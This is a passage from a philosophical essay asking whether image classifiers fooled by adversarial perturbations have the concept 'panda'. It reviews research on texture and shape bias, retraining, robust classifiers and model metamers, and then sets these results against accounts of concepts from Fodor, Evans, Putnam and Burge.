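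Findings by Stevinson and colleagues would make it plausible that a network's errors and successes have the same cause. The overlaps between features in their image classifiers were much the same from one training run to the next, and they followed resemblance, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar things. If features overlap because the objects share visible properties, then what leaks from one feature to another is often relevant evidence, and it may help the network classify ordinary photographs. The more relevant it is, the less this interference counts as an outside disturbance. Interference excuses a mistaken "gibbon" label only to the extent that the features leaking into "gibbon" are irrelevant to gibbons, as a teapot's would be.

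### What a fooled network still registers

A defender of GoogLeNet would like to show that the network still represented the panda internally. In one sense it must have, because the perturbation barely changes the input, so the first layers contain almost everything they contained before. But the final output gives almost no confidence to "panda". The defense depends on how far the information about the panda gets through the network, and whether the computation that produces the answer uses it.

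In the two-unit example, the information that distinguishes the altered panda from a gibbon is lost at the two units. The altered panda produces outputs of 0.3 and 0.4, and so does an unaltered photograph of a gibbon with 0.3 of panda evidence and 0.4 of gibbon evidence. No readout of those two units, however powerful, can distinguish the pictures, although anyone with access to the input could do so from the teapot evidence.

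Something similar can happen in real networks. Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of one object until the last hidden layer of an ordinary network responded almost as it did to a photograph of a different object. The altered picture still looked more like the first photograph to people. Where the match is close, a readout of that layer must give the wrong object, because nothing in the layer's activity identifies the right one. When they used a robust classifier instead, the altered pictures looked like the second photograph.

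These pictures are a worst case, since the researchers set out to match an entire layer. An attacker who only wants a different label may leave more of the original object's features intact. The increase from 126 to 351 active features in ResNet18 is consistent with the original features surviving among many new ones, but we can't tell from the count which features are active.

If no readout could find the panda in a late layer, that would not by itself show a lack of competence. A reader who knows the grammar can still get lost in a nested sentence and lose the first noun from memory. If a readout did find the panda, its success might come from its own training rather than the network's. In Wallace's digits example, a network with enough training learned to read digits with 91 per cent accuracy from labels on pictures of clothes. To reduce this risk, researchers usually keep readouts simple,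 as Li and colleagues did. They can also train the same readout on a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, it has found information that was already in the picture and that the network's training did nothing to bring out.

Vision-language models allow a more direct comparison because many consist of a visual encoder, which turns the picture into internal activity, and a language model, which uses that activity to answer. If a readout of the encoder identifies the panda in a perturbed picture but the full model answers "gibbon", the error arises after the encoder. This would narrow down the cause, but the readout has been trained on the task and the language model may not have been, so the comparison may favor the readout.

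An experiment can more easily show that a model is able to answer questions it gets wrong if the weights stay fixed and only the conditions change. Millière and Rathkopf cite one by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which a language model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could generate a longer chain of reasoning before answering. Extra reasoning has not reliably helped with perturbed pictures, as o3's mistakes showed.

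Changing a network's activity is a stronger test than any readout of whether the network uses a feature. Stevinson and colleagues note that researchers have used readouts and autoencoders to find directions in networks' activity that represent the language of a text, the state of a board game or a geographical place, and that changing the activity along those directions changes the output. These features are therefore part of the computation, not just correlated with it.

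The corresponding experiment on the altered panda would have to remove the interference and leave the panda evidence, the term $a_j$ in the formula for interference, unchanged. Raising $a_j$ by adding activity along the "panda" direction would prove little, because enough of it would make a network answer "panda" to almost anything. If the performance reading is right, the network will answer "panda" again once the interference is removed, and the same correction will not change the network's labels for ordinary photographs of gibbons. If the correction also made the network worse at recognising real gibbons, the researchers would have removed part of what it uses to recognise them.

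## Whether retraining reveals a competence or creates one

Correcting a network's activity without changing its weights would test what that network can already do. Retraining changes the weights, which makes it much harder to tell what a success proves. Firestone discusses networks that had classified objects by surface texture but began to classify them by shape, as people do, after training on suitable pictures. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape before, but "didn't employ that humanlike strategy until their environment invited it".

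### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons, such as cat, elephant, clock or truck. Four networks classified the same pictures. All four had already correctly labelled the separate pictures of the original objects and textures.

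The usual measure, *shape bias*, counts only answers that match one of the two ingredients:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

For pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among those that name either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2 per cent and ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, 22.1 per cent. The measure ignores all other answers, and there can be many. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 that named the shape in 11.7 per cent of such pictures and the texture in 48.4 per cent. Its shape bias was 19.5 per cent, but it named neither the shape nor the texture in 40 per cent of the pictures.

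Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label but shape still did. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81 per cent. It was also more accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs under most kinds of distortion, such as noise and altered contrast, although it had not been trained on any of them.

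Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, doubt that the networks relied mainly on texture in the first place. In the test pictures, the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, which gives a network more texture to use. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. The supposed textures also contain fragments of shape, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) illustrates by tracing the outlines inside them.

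Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away much of the texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares. The 20 people they tested kept 98 per cent after smoothing and 76 per cent after shuffling. These results suggest that the network relied mostly on small pieces of shape, and that training on paintings may have taught it to combine pieces it was already using. But smoothing never removes all the texture, so the network may have used some of what was left.

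### Teaching and removing an obstacle

The retrained network, which scored 81 per cent, is a different system from the original, which scored 22. Geirhos and colleagues started with the ImageNet network and trained it for 60 passes through roughly 1.3 million repainted pictures, each with its correct label, for a total of nearly 80 million labelled examples. The result shows that the ResNet-50 design can learn to classify by shape, but not how much of that competence the original network already had.

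By Firestone's own example, someone who speaks only English lacks knowledge of Mandarin, even if a few years of lessons would supply it.

His two cases from psychology differ in the same way. Researchers studying the infants changed only the test, whereas those working with Nim spent years trying to change the chimpanzee himself. They wanted to know whether he could *acquire* language, and lessons are a fair way to find that out. The shape experiment resembles Nim's case, except that the training worked. It is good evidence that convolutional networks can classify by shape, and Firestone can fairly use it for that because he is comparing kinds of system, but it is poor evidence that GoogLeNet, trained only on ordinary photographs, already had the ability.

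One way to tell whether retraining has taught a system something or only removed an obstacle is to ask what the same treatment would do for a system that certainly lacks the competence. Glasses can let a short-sighted child read the blackboard, but they carry no information about letters and would not help a child who had never learned to read. Lessons could help that child because they supply the information needed for the test. Eighty million labelled examples can turn a network with random weights into a working classifier, so success after that much training is weak evidence of earlier knowledge. However, Geirhos and colleagues got better results by starting from the ImageNet weights than by starting from scratch, which suggests that the original network's training contributed something.

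Other researchers have obtained shape-based answers without changing a network's weights. Young children who learn a word for a new object extend it to other things of the same shape. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) made the pictures and procedure more like those psychologists use to test children, and already trained networks preferred shape to texture. Changing the test in this way is much closer than retraining to what researchers did with the infants.

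In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) moved the shape bias of vision-language models as low as 49 per cent and as high as 72 per cent by changing only the instructions, with little effect on accuracy. An instruction such as "Identify the primary shape in the image" specifies which feature to report but not what a cat's outline looks like, so the model must already have had that information. But the instructions did not bring shape bias near the human level, and steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape.

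### Where light fine-tuning falls

Light fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust only a small part of a network or train it only briefly, falls between giving a new instruction and retraining for 60 passes. It can help only if the network already contains something to build on, and good evidence shows that ordinary networks contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze two of them and trained simple readouts to name the shape in pictures like the cat-and-elephant ones. The readouts were right 77.9 per cent of the time on AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 66.2 per cent on a late layer of ResNet-50, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell in the layers that followed, which suggests that the networks discard some information about shape just before the output. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that a network learns most of what it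 encodes about shape in the first few passes through its training data.

The lightest kind of fine-tuning replaces only the last layer. That layer computes the score of label $k$ as a weighted sum of the features $h_i$ that the earlier layers supply:

$$z_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, h_i$$

New weights $w_{ki}$ alter how much each feature counts towards each label without changing the features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares the results of using new weights in an ordinary ResNet-50 with those of training every layer.

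| Retraining | Shape bias | Correct on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer, ordinary and repainted pictures | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Last layer, repainted pictures only | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| All layers, ordinary and repainted pictures | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| All layers, repainted pictures only | 81.4% | 60.3% |

With repainted pictures alone, the new last layer gained 12.6 of the 60 points that full training gained, or about a fifth. With both kinds of picture, it gained 9.2 of 13.3 points, or about two thirds. So the ordinary network had shape features that its last layer underused, but the large gain that Firestone cites depended mostly on changes in earlier layers.

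The same method is better at correcting a reliance on backgrounds. In a collection of bird photographs where the background usually indicates the type of bird, training a new last layer raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. The network seems to have already learned nearly everything it needed about the birds but given the background too much weight.

Retraining the last layer still does more than remove an obstacle. In ResNet-50, that layer has about two million weights, and labelled examples set all of them. Someone might easily tell two birdsongs apart without having learned which bird sings which. A short lesson would be enough for her to start naming the birds because she could already hear the difference, but she couldn't name them before the lesson. Light fine-tuning can likewise show that a network already had most of the ingredients of a competence.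 As with readouts, applying the same tuning to a network with random weights would show how much the tuning itself supplied.

Training data can also prevent a network from acquiring a competence that its design allows. Hermann and colleagues found that training on random crops, a common practice that often cuts off part of the object, makes networks rely more on texture. When they used larger crops, distorted the colours and added blur and noise, a ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 62.2 per cent without any repainted pictures, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. They suggest that people and networks may differ less in their internal workings than in the data they see. That may well explain how the difference arises, but the network trained on random crops would still lack whatever it had not learned from its data.

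### How adversarial training works

None of the distortions in the shape experiments was adversarial. In adversarial training, a program takes each photograph in the training set, searches for the permitted change δ that raises the training penalty $J$ the most, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the penalty on the altered photograph:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

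Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the program takes a few small gradient steps and, after each one, resets any value that exceeds ε to the limit. Three steps per photograph are enough to produce a strong robust classifier, but training then takes several times as much computation.

Adversarial training is plainly teaching, since every altered picture comes with its correct label. If a robust classifier still answers "panda" where GoogLeNet answered "gibbon", that is no evidence of GoogLeNet's competence. It is relevant to whether networks can come to see as people do, and several findings suggest that robust classifiers have moved in that direction. For example, Gaziv and colleagues could change what people saw with perturbations from robust classifiers, but perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

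Studies of the brain provide similar evidence. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments in which pictures designed with robust networks changed activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. They also cite a 2026 study in which robust networks gave stronger control over that activity than ordinary networks did.

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used brain scans of four people who had each looked at the same 1,000 pictures. They used the internal activity of various networks to predict responses in brain areas that specialise in faces, bodies and scenes. Ordinary and robust networks predicted these responses about equally well. But by altering a picture imperceptibly, they could push an ordinary network's prediction far outside the expected range, while robust networks' predictions were much more stable. They did not record brain responses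 to the altered pictures, so the result favours robust networks only if a real brain area would barely respond to a change the person cannot see, which is a reasonable assumption.

### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

A picture made with a robust network can affect people even if the network and people share only some of their sensitivities. Reznik and colleagues' experiment, published in November 2026, is a more demanding test because they searched for pictures on which robust classifiers disagree.

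They took four robust classifiers, two of them convolutional and two built on self-attention, and eight categories, including lion, tailed frog, container ship and race car. For each pair of classifiers, an evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier was confident of category $A$ and the other of category $B$. The search minimised

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

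where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities for picture $x$. The sum approaches zero only when both are nearly certain of their different answers. Because the generator had learned from ImageNet, the pictures contain object-like forms and do not look like static. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of categories and three pictures for each made 1,008 pictures. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each with no time limit, choosing between the two labels and rating their confidence, so that ten people judged every picture.

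Each of the four classifiers matched an individual's choice between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures made to set it against another classifier. The majority view of the other nine people matched the individual's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The classifiers still scored only 45 to 55 per cent on pictures where all ten people agreed, so ambiguous pictures do not explain the gap. On a finer measure that takes account of confidence, the two convolutional networks weakly resembled people.

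It would be easy to read too much into the figures near 50. On each picture the two classifiers give different answers and the person has to choose one of them, so exactly one classifier matches. Their scores against each other must add up to 100 per cent, and the average for the four must be 50 however people answer:

$$\frac{51.3 + 50.8 + 49.3 + 48.6}{4} = 50.0$$

The design does not fix how that total is divided among the four classifiers. If one of them had categorised as people do, it would have scored about 86 per cent and the other three about 38 per cent on average. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, and that classifier scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent. In the real data, none of the four stood out like this.

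But the figures would also be near 50 if all four were quite human-like and each made a few mistakes of its own, because the search would find those mistakes and fill the test with them. The figures show that researchers can find confident disagreements with people in all four, but not how common they are.

The 17 robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures matched people 67.3 per cent of the time, whereas people matched one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 14-point gap is 11.9 to 16.0. The gap might be smaller on ordinary photographs, since these pictures were selected because two robust classifiers disagreed about them. The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time, so they do not seem to share a single non-human way of sorting these pictures.

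Among the 17 classifiers, those that best resisted attacks were not noticeably closer to people, although a sample this small could easily hide a modest trend. A plausible reason, offered by Reznik and colleagues, is that adversarial training fixes the label only within a small distance of each training photograph, and these pictures lie further away.

Many of the pictures are odd hybrids, and the only standard for labeling them correctly is what people call them. The disagreements are therefore good evidence that robust classifiers do not yet see as people do, but weaker evidence about whether a classifier has the concept "lion", since two people who have that concept may also disagree about a strange enough picture.

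### Labels that outlast the object

Robust classifiers can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping a label after people can no longer recognise the object. In the study of colour, *metamers* are physically different lights that look the same. A *model metamer* is a picture that produces nearly the same internal activity in a network as a natural picture, though the two may look quite different to people. According to Reznik and colleagues, Feather and colleagues found in 2023 that people recognised a network's metamers about as well as other networks did. When people could not recognise one, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what a network treats as equivalent is therefore specific to that network.

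Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced a similar failure by turning the usual attack around. The attacker must now change the picture by *at least* a given distance while keeping the network's original, correct label. Starting from small CIFAR-10 photographs, the program repeatedly lowers the penalty for the correct label and pushes the picture outwards whenever it comes too close to the original. At the largest distance, 16, the average change is

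$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{3{,}072}} \approx 0.29$$

per colour value, or about 74 of the 255 brightness steps. A ResNet-18 kept the right label with almost complete confidence at every distance. Five people named the object correctly in 85 per cent of the untouched photographs, 63 per cent at a distance of 5 and 8 per cent at 16, where they usually answered that they could not tell. This was a tiny pilot, and the last figure rests on 12 judgements.

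The people did just as badly with random noise of the same size, so the behaviour to explain is the network's. In the small photographs, some of the object probably survives the attack, and the network may detect what people miss. A second network recognised 48.5 per cent of these photographs at the largest distance, compared with 14.5 per cent under equally strong random noise. This doesn't explain the results with larger photographs. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, recognised 33 per cent of the altered pictures and 61 per cent of those with random noise. The attack had destroyed more of the visible object than random noise would, yet the network under attack, a ResNet-152, was as confident as before.

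Adversarial training did not help. A robust ResNet-18, which withstood 45 per cent of ordinary attacks, kept its label on all of these pictures. Its training had penalised it for changing its label after small changes to a picture, but had included no pictures from which the object had disappeared. A classifier that labelled every picture "panda" would also keep its label under attack, so a stable label is evidence of the concept only if the classifier also drops the label when the panda is no longer visible.

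## What it takes to have the concept "panda"

A classifier that gave the label "panda" whenever a panda was visible, and never otherwise, would sort pictures perfectly. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be enough for having the concept, and many think it isn't even necessary. They also disagree about what concepts are. According to *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023), most cognitive scientists take them to be mental representations, the parts that make up thoughts. Others take them to be abilities, so that having the concept "cat" might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain conclusions about them. Followers of the logician Gottlob Frege take them to be abstract objects, the meanings people grasp when they understand words.

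On any of these views, one can ask what a system must be able to do, or be like, to have a particular concept. The answers are easiest to compare on a single case, and the case used here is a classifier that only takes in a picture and returns a score for each of 1,000 labels. It is right about nearly all ordinary photographs of pandas and wrong about nearly all perturbed ones.

### Telling pandas from other things

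The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), states the sorting account carefully in order to attack it. On this account, anyone who has the concept of an observable kind can sort things into those that belong to the kind and those that don't. Fodor points out that this ability must be limited. Some dogs died long ago without leaving a trace, and there could be dogs so like cats that no human could tell the difference. If having the concept "dog" meant sorting all of these correctly, no human would have it. The account can therefore require at most that someone respond selectively to good instances, such as typical dogs, in favourable conditions.

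The classifier meets that standard on ordinary photographs. The perturbed ones count against it only if they also show good instances in favourable conditions. The panda in them is as typical as before, so the question is whether the conditions are favourable. They are for people, who can still see the panda, but an attacker has made them as unfavourable as possible for the network. Someone defending the classifier cannot just define favourable conditions as those in which it succeeds, because any classifier that is ever right would then meet the standard. But they could define the conditions beforehand, for example as unaltered photographs with the whole animal in view, which would exclude the perturbed photographs.

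We can learn little from perturbed pictures about how well a classifier sorts good instances, but we can learn a good deal about which concept its sorting shows. Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept "barker" but lacks the concept "dog" can then sort dogs from everything else without a mistake. Fodor holds that which concept the sorting shows depends partly on how the person *would* sort a dog that didn't bark, or something else that did. Perturbations can create similar cases by weakening the fragile patterns that usually accompany pandas in a picture of a panda, or by adding those patterns to a picture of a bus. If the classifier sorts these pictures by the patterns, it may have been sorting by something like "panda-pattern" all along.

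Fodor thinks that even hypothetical cases cannot fully settle which concept someone has. Every possible triangle is also a closed three-sided figure, so nobody could sort the two differently, yet someone might have one of these concepts without the other. Only sorting *by* the concept "triangle" guarantees that someone has it, but this requires already having the concept, so the definition is circular. *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004), a reply in the same issue of the journal, argues that Fodor's own theory of content is open to the same objections. The circularity is not much of a problem for testing a classifier, because pandas and panda-patterns can occur separately and researchers can make pictures that show one without the other.

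### An internal state that tracks pandas

Another definition of having a concept requires the system to have an internal state that carries information about pandas and guides its behaviour. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives a version for neural networks, in which part of a network represents a concept if it meets two conditions. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. The second condition excludes parts that respond to pandas but don't influence the answer.

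*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) uses a deliberately undemanding account of concepts, in which a network can have them without consciousness or mental states. Following Frege, Räz separates a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. A network's patterns of activity show whether it has the extension. To have the meaning, the network must also represent some of the concept's connections, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur.

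Räz thinks networks get part of the way to meaning. Bau and colleagues found that a network trained only to label scenes had developed units that responded to aeroplanes, apparently because aeroplanes help identify hangars and airfields. But a person has to decide that the units detect aeroplanes. For the network, what we take for an aeroplane may be "a shiny tube with horizontal bars".

The classifier gets the extension of "panda" roughly right on ordinary pictures. Räz mentions that adversarial examples may be failures to represent anything, but allows that they may also contain useful patterns. Either way, the network still has the state that responds to ordinary pandas.

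How much information that state carries depends on what else can set it off. Suppose that one photograph in 1,000 shows a panda, and that the classifier answers "panda" for 95 per cent of these and for one in 10,000 of the others. When it answers "panda", the probability that the picture shows one is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.90$$

If an attacker now perturbs one in every 100 of the other photographs towards "panda", and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the probability that a photograph labelled "panda" shows a panda falls to about 9 per cent, although the network has not changed. Similarly, a smoke alarm that is informative about fires in a kitchen is nearly useless in a theatre with a smoke machine.

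On this account, the perturbations matter only where they are common. This is awkward because people do not lose a concept by moving somewhere with more fakes. A supporter could reply that the state should be judged by how well it tracked pandas where the system acquired it, and that the classifier passes that test.

### What follows from being a panda

Some philosophers think that a concept's connections with other concepts make it the concept it is. *Inferential theories of concepts*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, gives the example of "water", which is linked to "clear", "drinkable" and "liquid". On this view, as Fodor states it, having a concept requires being disposed to draw, or at least to accept, some of the inferences that a thought permits because it contains the concept. For example, if an old woman swallowed a tree, it follows that she swallowed something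 vegetable, which would not follow if she had swallowed a fly. Likewise, someone who has the concept "panda" should be ready to conclude from "There is a panda in the garden" that there is an animal in the garden.

It is hard to say which inferences are required for having the concept. If all of them are, two people who disagree about how much bamboo pandas eat do not share the concept, so they are not really disagreeing about pandas. If only some are, some principle must separate the inferences that belong to the concept from mere facts about pandas, and Fodor doubts that anyone will find one. Zoologists argued for a long time about whether giant pandas were bears or closer to raccoons. They presumably shared the concept while they argued, so having it cannot have required believing that a panda is a bear.

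The classifier cannot make the required inferences, whichever ones are chosen, because it does nothing with the label "panda" after producing it. Somebody could add up its scores for all the animal labels and report the total as its score for "animal", but that person would have supplied the knowledge of which labels are animals. The connections Räz describes, from fur and paws to "cat", lead to the label, not from it, though a very lenient inferential theorist might accept them. A classifier that withstood every adversarial perturbation would fail in the same way.

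### Recombining thoughts

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) quotes him as saying that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which they have a conception. Evans also meant the constraint to cover changes of subject. Someone who can think that the panda is asleep and that the keeper is hungry can therefore also think that the panda is hungry and that the keeper is asleep. With ten subjects and 20 properties, 30 concepts give 200 possible thoughts. A creature that had to learn 200 separate responses, one for each thought, would show no sign of having the 30 concepts.

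Evans allowed exceptions to the constraint. A person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime, and he conceded that human thought may only approximate the ideal. Clapp and Duhau show that the constraint can be very strict or nearly empty, depending on what counts as being able to think something, what counts as entertaining a thought, and how many combinations a person must be able to think. It is doubtful that people satisfy the strictest version. *The generality of particular thought* also argues against a strong version and for a weaker one.

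The classifier meets only a very low standard for having the concept "panda". It can apply "panda" to one picture and "gibbon" to another, and it could have applied them the other way round, as the perturbed panda shows. But it can apply only its own labels, and only to the picture it is given. It cannot represent a panda as hungry, or represent the panda in a picture it processed yesterday. Clapp and Duhau mention a proposal by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp that a creature can think a thought only if it can do so independently of any particular stimulus. The classifier fails this requirement because it computes nothing until someone gives it a picture.

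### Fodor's conditions and an attempt to test them

Fodor holds that having the concept "dog" is just being able to think about dogs "as such". The qualification matters because someone can think about Granny's favourite animals, which happen to be dogs, without thinking of them as dogs. The definition doesn't require recognising dogs or knowing anything about them. Prinz and Clark object in *Putting Concepts to Work* that this would allow for a thinker who never does anything, whereas in evolved creatures thinking exists to guide action. The classifier does poorly by either standard, because it shows no sign of thinking about pandas as such and its labels guide no action unless an engineer connects them to something.

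"Thinking about pandas as such" is hard to test for in an experiment. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) started instead from five conditions that Fodor set out in 1998: concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, many of them are learned, and different people can share them.

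To test networks against most of these, Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures of 18 invented kinds. Each kind combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edges. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. They used five image networks, three of them already trained on ImageNet or on captioned pictures, and trained simple readouts to name the kinds and to detect their layouts, shapes and edges.

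The networks did well on the first three tests. When two pictures differed in just one ingredient, the readouts identified the kinds correctly about 98 per cent of the time. When each kind had a usual colour in training (99 per cent of daxes were red, for example), the three pretrained networks dropped to about 75 per cent once colour stopped being a guide, still well above the 5.6 per cent expected by chance. Next, detectors trained to find vertical layouts among ovals had to find them among rectangles. They were right about three quarters of the time after training on a single setting, and more often after training on several. When Lovering and Pavlick then erased the activity that distinguished the layouts, the detectors could mostly no longer find the layout but could still find the shape and the edges.

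All five networks failed the last test, which checked whether the ingredients affected the answer. With the layout erased, a network should no longer be able to tell a dax from a "slup", which differs from it only in layout. The networks still told them apart far more often than chance would predict, so their naming depended at most partly on what the detectors had found. Lovering and Pavlick warn that the erasing method may be at fault, since it removes only one simple direction of activity at a time. When they used it repeatedly, it damaged the other ingredients too.

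They also gave the naming task to 150 people, who saw three examples of each kind. The most popular answer was right only 63 per cent of the time, partly because people confused clean edges with fuzzy ones. Lovering and Pavlick do not infer that people lack the concepts since, as they remark, someone might mistake a cat for a skunk and still have the concept of a cat.

Lovering and Pavlick tested no adversarial examples, but their remark bears on the perturbed panda. If concepts are separate from perception, a wrong label may show only that something went wrong in perception. They add that Fodor's conditions do not settle what to make of a system that is misled by colour, because a program that explicitly manipulates symbols could be misled in the same way. So the perturbations leave open whether the classifier meets Fodor's conditions. The greater problem is that it outputs nothing about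 pandas without a picture, whereas a person can think about pandas when none are in sight.

### Borrowing a concept from other people

Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he argues that the word "elm" still referred to elms when he used it, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Speakers must still know something themselves, since someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger hasn't acquired the word "tiger". Putnam thought that English speakers must know what tigers look like and be able to tell them from leopards, but need not be able to tell elms from beeches. Another community might require its speakers to tell the trees apart too.

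Putnam was writing about words, and cheerfully admitted that his *concept* of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point to thoughts, in three steps:

1. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, but also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints. He is surprised, accepts this, and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.
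2. Now imagine the same man, with the same body, experiences and habits, in a community where "arthritis" also covers certain pains outside the joints.
3. In that community he would have no beliefs about arthritis, because neither he nor the people around him would have a word that means arthritis. His beliefs would be about a broader group of ailments.

Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so which concept he has must depend partly on the people around him. Burge also concludes that the man in the first step has beliefs about arthritis, although he misunderstands what it is.

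A classifier also gets its labels from people, who decided which training photographs to file under "panda". Their decisions may help to fix what the label refers to, but whether the classifier has the concept is a separate question. Burge's patient got his word from others, but he also treats the doctor as knowing better and changes his mind. The classifier can neither ask for a correction nor receive one, and if engineers retrain it, it changes without having consulted anybody. On this account, the classifier fails because it cannot defer to anyone as the patient does. Its errors on perturbed pictures would be forgivable, much as Putnam's errors about trees were.

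### A zoologist, a patient and a child

Any account of concepts also has to give sensible answers about people, including three imagined people who differ from the classifier. The first is a zoologist, blind from birth, who has spent thirty years studying how pandas digest bamboo. The second has visual agnosia, a condition in which brain damage leaves people able to see but unable to recognise things by sight. This patient calls a photograph of a panda "gibbon" but can describe pandas from memory as well as ever. The third is a young child who calls red pandas "pandas" and thinks they are the same kind of animal as the black and white ones.

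| What the concept requires | Classifier | Do the perturbed pictures matter? | Zoologist | Patient | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting good instances | Passes | Yes, to which concept it sorts by | Fails by sight | Fails by sight | Passes in part |
| A state that tracks pandas and guides behaviour | Passes on ordinary pictures | Only where they are common | Passes | Passes, but not through sight | Tracks two animals as one |
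| Drawing inferences | Fails | No | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Recombining thoughts | Fails, unless the standard is very low | No | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Thinking about pandas as such | Shows no sign of it | No | Passes | Passes | Disputed |
| Relying on a community | Fails | No | Passes | Passes | Passes if she accepts correction |

The zoologist is a serious problem for the sorting account. Fodor notes that, on such an account, a colour-blind person plausibly lacks the concept "red", and he is content to leave that case vague. But it would be absurd to leave it vague whether a leading expert on pandas has the concept "panda". A defender of the account can let her sort by touch, by a laboratory test or by asking a colleague, but then classifying photographs is just one way of telling pandas from other things, and people can have the concept without being able to do it. Putnam's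 requirement that speakers know what an animal looks like does not exclude her either, provided that knowing a description is enough, because she knows that pandas are black and white.

The patient makes the same mistake as the classifier, so she is a counterexample to the sceptic's premise that nothing with the concept would label a picture of a panda "gibbon". We excuse her mistake because she can show her knowledge in other ways. She can say that pandas have dark patches around their eyes, and if someone tells her what is in the photograph, she can explain what the animal eats and why it is sitting in bamboo. If she could no longer do that either, a doctor would suspect that she had lost more than recognition. Her case supports the distinction between competence and performance, but it gives very little reason to credit the classifier with the concept, because the classifier can only label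 pictures.

The child does worse than the classifier on ordinary photographs. ImageNet has separate labels for the giant panda and the red panda, and a good classifier seldom mixes them up. But the child knows that pandas are alive, that they eat, and that a toy panda is not a real one. Most people would say that she has the concept but is wrong about which animals it covers.

Burge's three steps fit her well. In a community that used "panda" for both animals, the same child would be making no mistake and would have a different concept. This is close to the word's real history, since English speakers called the red panda a "panda" before they gave the name to the giant panda. On a strict sorting account, she already has the broader concept because that is how she sorts. But then she has made no mistake in our community either, and it is hard to see what her parents are correcting.

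### Whether the concept would be a human one

Even if the classifier has a concept, it may not be the one people have. Freiesleben examines the common argument among engineers that because people use concepts to recognise objects, a network that recognises the same objects must have developed the same concepts. This does not follow, because there is usually more than one way to recognise an object. A network could tell sweaters from shoes by their shape, by cues people also use, such as laces, by a knitting texture people never attend to, or by an incidental feature of the photographs, such as the background.

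Freiesleben finds evidence on both sides. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental features of its first set of photographs. Kim and colleagues found the direction in a network's activity that separates pictures with some property, such as being red, from pictures without it. They then measured how shifting the activity in that direction changed the labels. The label "fire engine" depended on colour, so networks use some properties for which people have concepts.

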